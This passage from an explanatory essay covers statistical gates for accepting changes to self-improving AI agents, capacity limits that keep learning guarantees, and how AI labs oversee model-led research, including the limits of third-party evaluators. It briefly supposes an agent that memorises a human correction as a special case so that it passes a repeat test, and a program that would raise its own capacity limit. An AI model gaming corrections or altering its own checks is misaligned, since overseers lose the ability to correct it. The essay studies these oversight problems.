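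Later changes need stronger evidence because their permitted error is smaller. The amount of evidence that many standard tests require grows with the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted error. That logarithm is about 3.7 for the first change, which has a permitted error of 2.5%, and about 16.8 for change 1,000, which has a permitted error of about 0.000005%. If the first change needed 100 test days, change 1,000 would need about 4.6 times as many, or 460.

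That calculation assumes that both changes bring equally large improvements. Later improvements may well be smaller, and detecting an improvement half as large generally takes four times as much evidence. If change 1,000 brought an improvement half as large, it would need about 1,800 test days, or five years of deliveries. A firm that can't wait that long will miss some real improvements.

The guarantee from Wu and colleagues also has conditions. Each test must stay within its stated error rate, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A proposer that has already seen the test days can break this condition by designing a planner to suit them. The firm must also set the permitted error for each change before seeing that change's test result, and the permitted errors must add up to no more than the budget.

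*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a later gate that deals with two more difficulties. First, an engineer who checks the results every evening and stops as soon as they look good will accept too many bad changes, so the gate uses tests that remain valid however often somebody looks at the results. Second, a change can alter the conditions in which the system works. For example, a faster planner might attract customers from further away, so that past days are no longer a good guide to future ones. The gate corrects for this shift and leaves the system unchanged when the evidence is unclear.

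Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was short and used a limited pool of possible changes. It showed that a system can run the gate and adopt changes through it, but didn't test whether the promised error rate holds over a long series of changes.

Even a gate that works perfectly covers only what its test measures. If the firm tests new planners only on driving time, the 5% limit does not protect it against late deliveries.

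### Whether the system can still learn

A change that improves an agent's present score can also make its future learning less reliable. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) calls this conflict the "utility-learning tension". The agent judges a change by its utility, such as a better fit to past data. But the change may let the agent consider so many possible explanations of the data that a good fit is no longer strong evidence that it will predict new data well.

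Suppose the delivery program has to predict which routes will run late. It picks the best of H prediction rules using n past routes. If those routes are a random sample of the routes it will face, then with 95% probability, every rule's error rate on the sample is within

√(ln(2H/0.05)/(2n))

of its true error rate. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 routes, this is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A rule that is wrong on 10% of past routes will therefore be wrong on at most about 17% of future ones.

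The program now rewrites itself so that it can use 2^1000 rules. That is enough to match every possible pattern of late and punctual deliveries, so one of the rules fits the past routes perfectly. The change is excellent by the program's criterion, but the margin has grown to 59 percentage points, so the perfect fit guarantees almost nothing about tomorrow's deliveries.

The number of rules is a simple measure of capacity, the range of patterns that a learner can fit. In their paper on whether agents remain correctable, Wang and colleagues state the condition for keeping such guarantees, which is that a single limit on capacity must cover every family of models the agent could reach by changes it would accept. Checking only the present version isn't enough, because a long series of acceptable changes might raise the capacity without limit.

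These guarantees are "distribution-free", meaning that they hold for any source of data. An agent that breaks the condition loses them, but it may still learn well. Large neural networks, for example, often have enough capacity to memorise their training data, and many still make good predictions about new data.

Wang and his co-authors apply the same idea to human correction. If an agent has far more capacity than the corrections can constrain, it may treat each correction as a special case. Suppose an engineer tells the delivery program that its ten-hour route on 5 March was too long. The program could learn to avoid long routes, or only to avoid that route on 5 March. Either way, it would pass a test that repeated the example.

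Wang and colleagues propose, among other remedies, update policies with two gates. The firm could use one gate to check that a planner performs better and the other to limit its capacity. The program would have to be unable to change that limit, because raising it would often improve the fit to past data.

### Who judges in the laboratories

AI companies now use their models to help build later models, so they have to decide who judges the work. Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by how much people take part. In some, a person reviews each change. In most of the work they survey, an automatic test provides the feedback, and people check the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, no person reviews the changes. Chen and colleagues found few closed loops, but they point out that outsiders can see only what companies choose to publish about their practices.

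Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, but that choosing which research problems matter remained a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues divide that choice into two parts. Better tests could help determine whether a line of research has worked, but people also have to decide what is worth testing, and that decision brings back the regress of standards.

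In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In August, Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index measures who leads the work, not how thoroughly people check the results or how often they reject them. Anthropic also said it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models share a blind spot with the models doing the research, they may miss the same mistakes.

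Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

How much these evaluators can add depends on their access and authority. If a company selects the results they see, they will be limited in much the same way as the evaluator in the robot experiments, which judged each attempt but didn't choose the starting positions. They would learn more if they could choose their own tests and examine changes that the company hadn't flagged. They would also need enough time, and tools that didn't depend entirely on the models they were evaluating. Even then, they could only advise unless they had the power to stop a change, and a company that had admitted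 them voluntarily might be able to withdraw that power.
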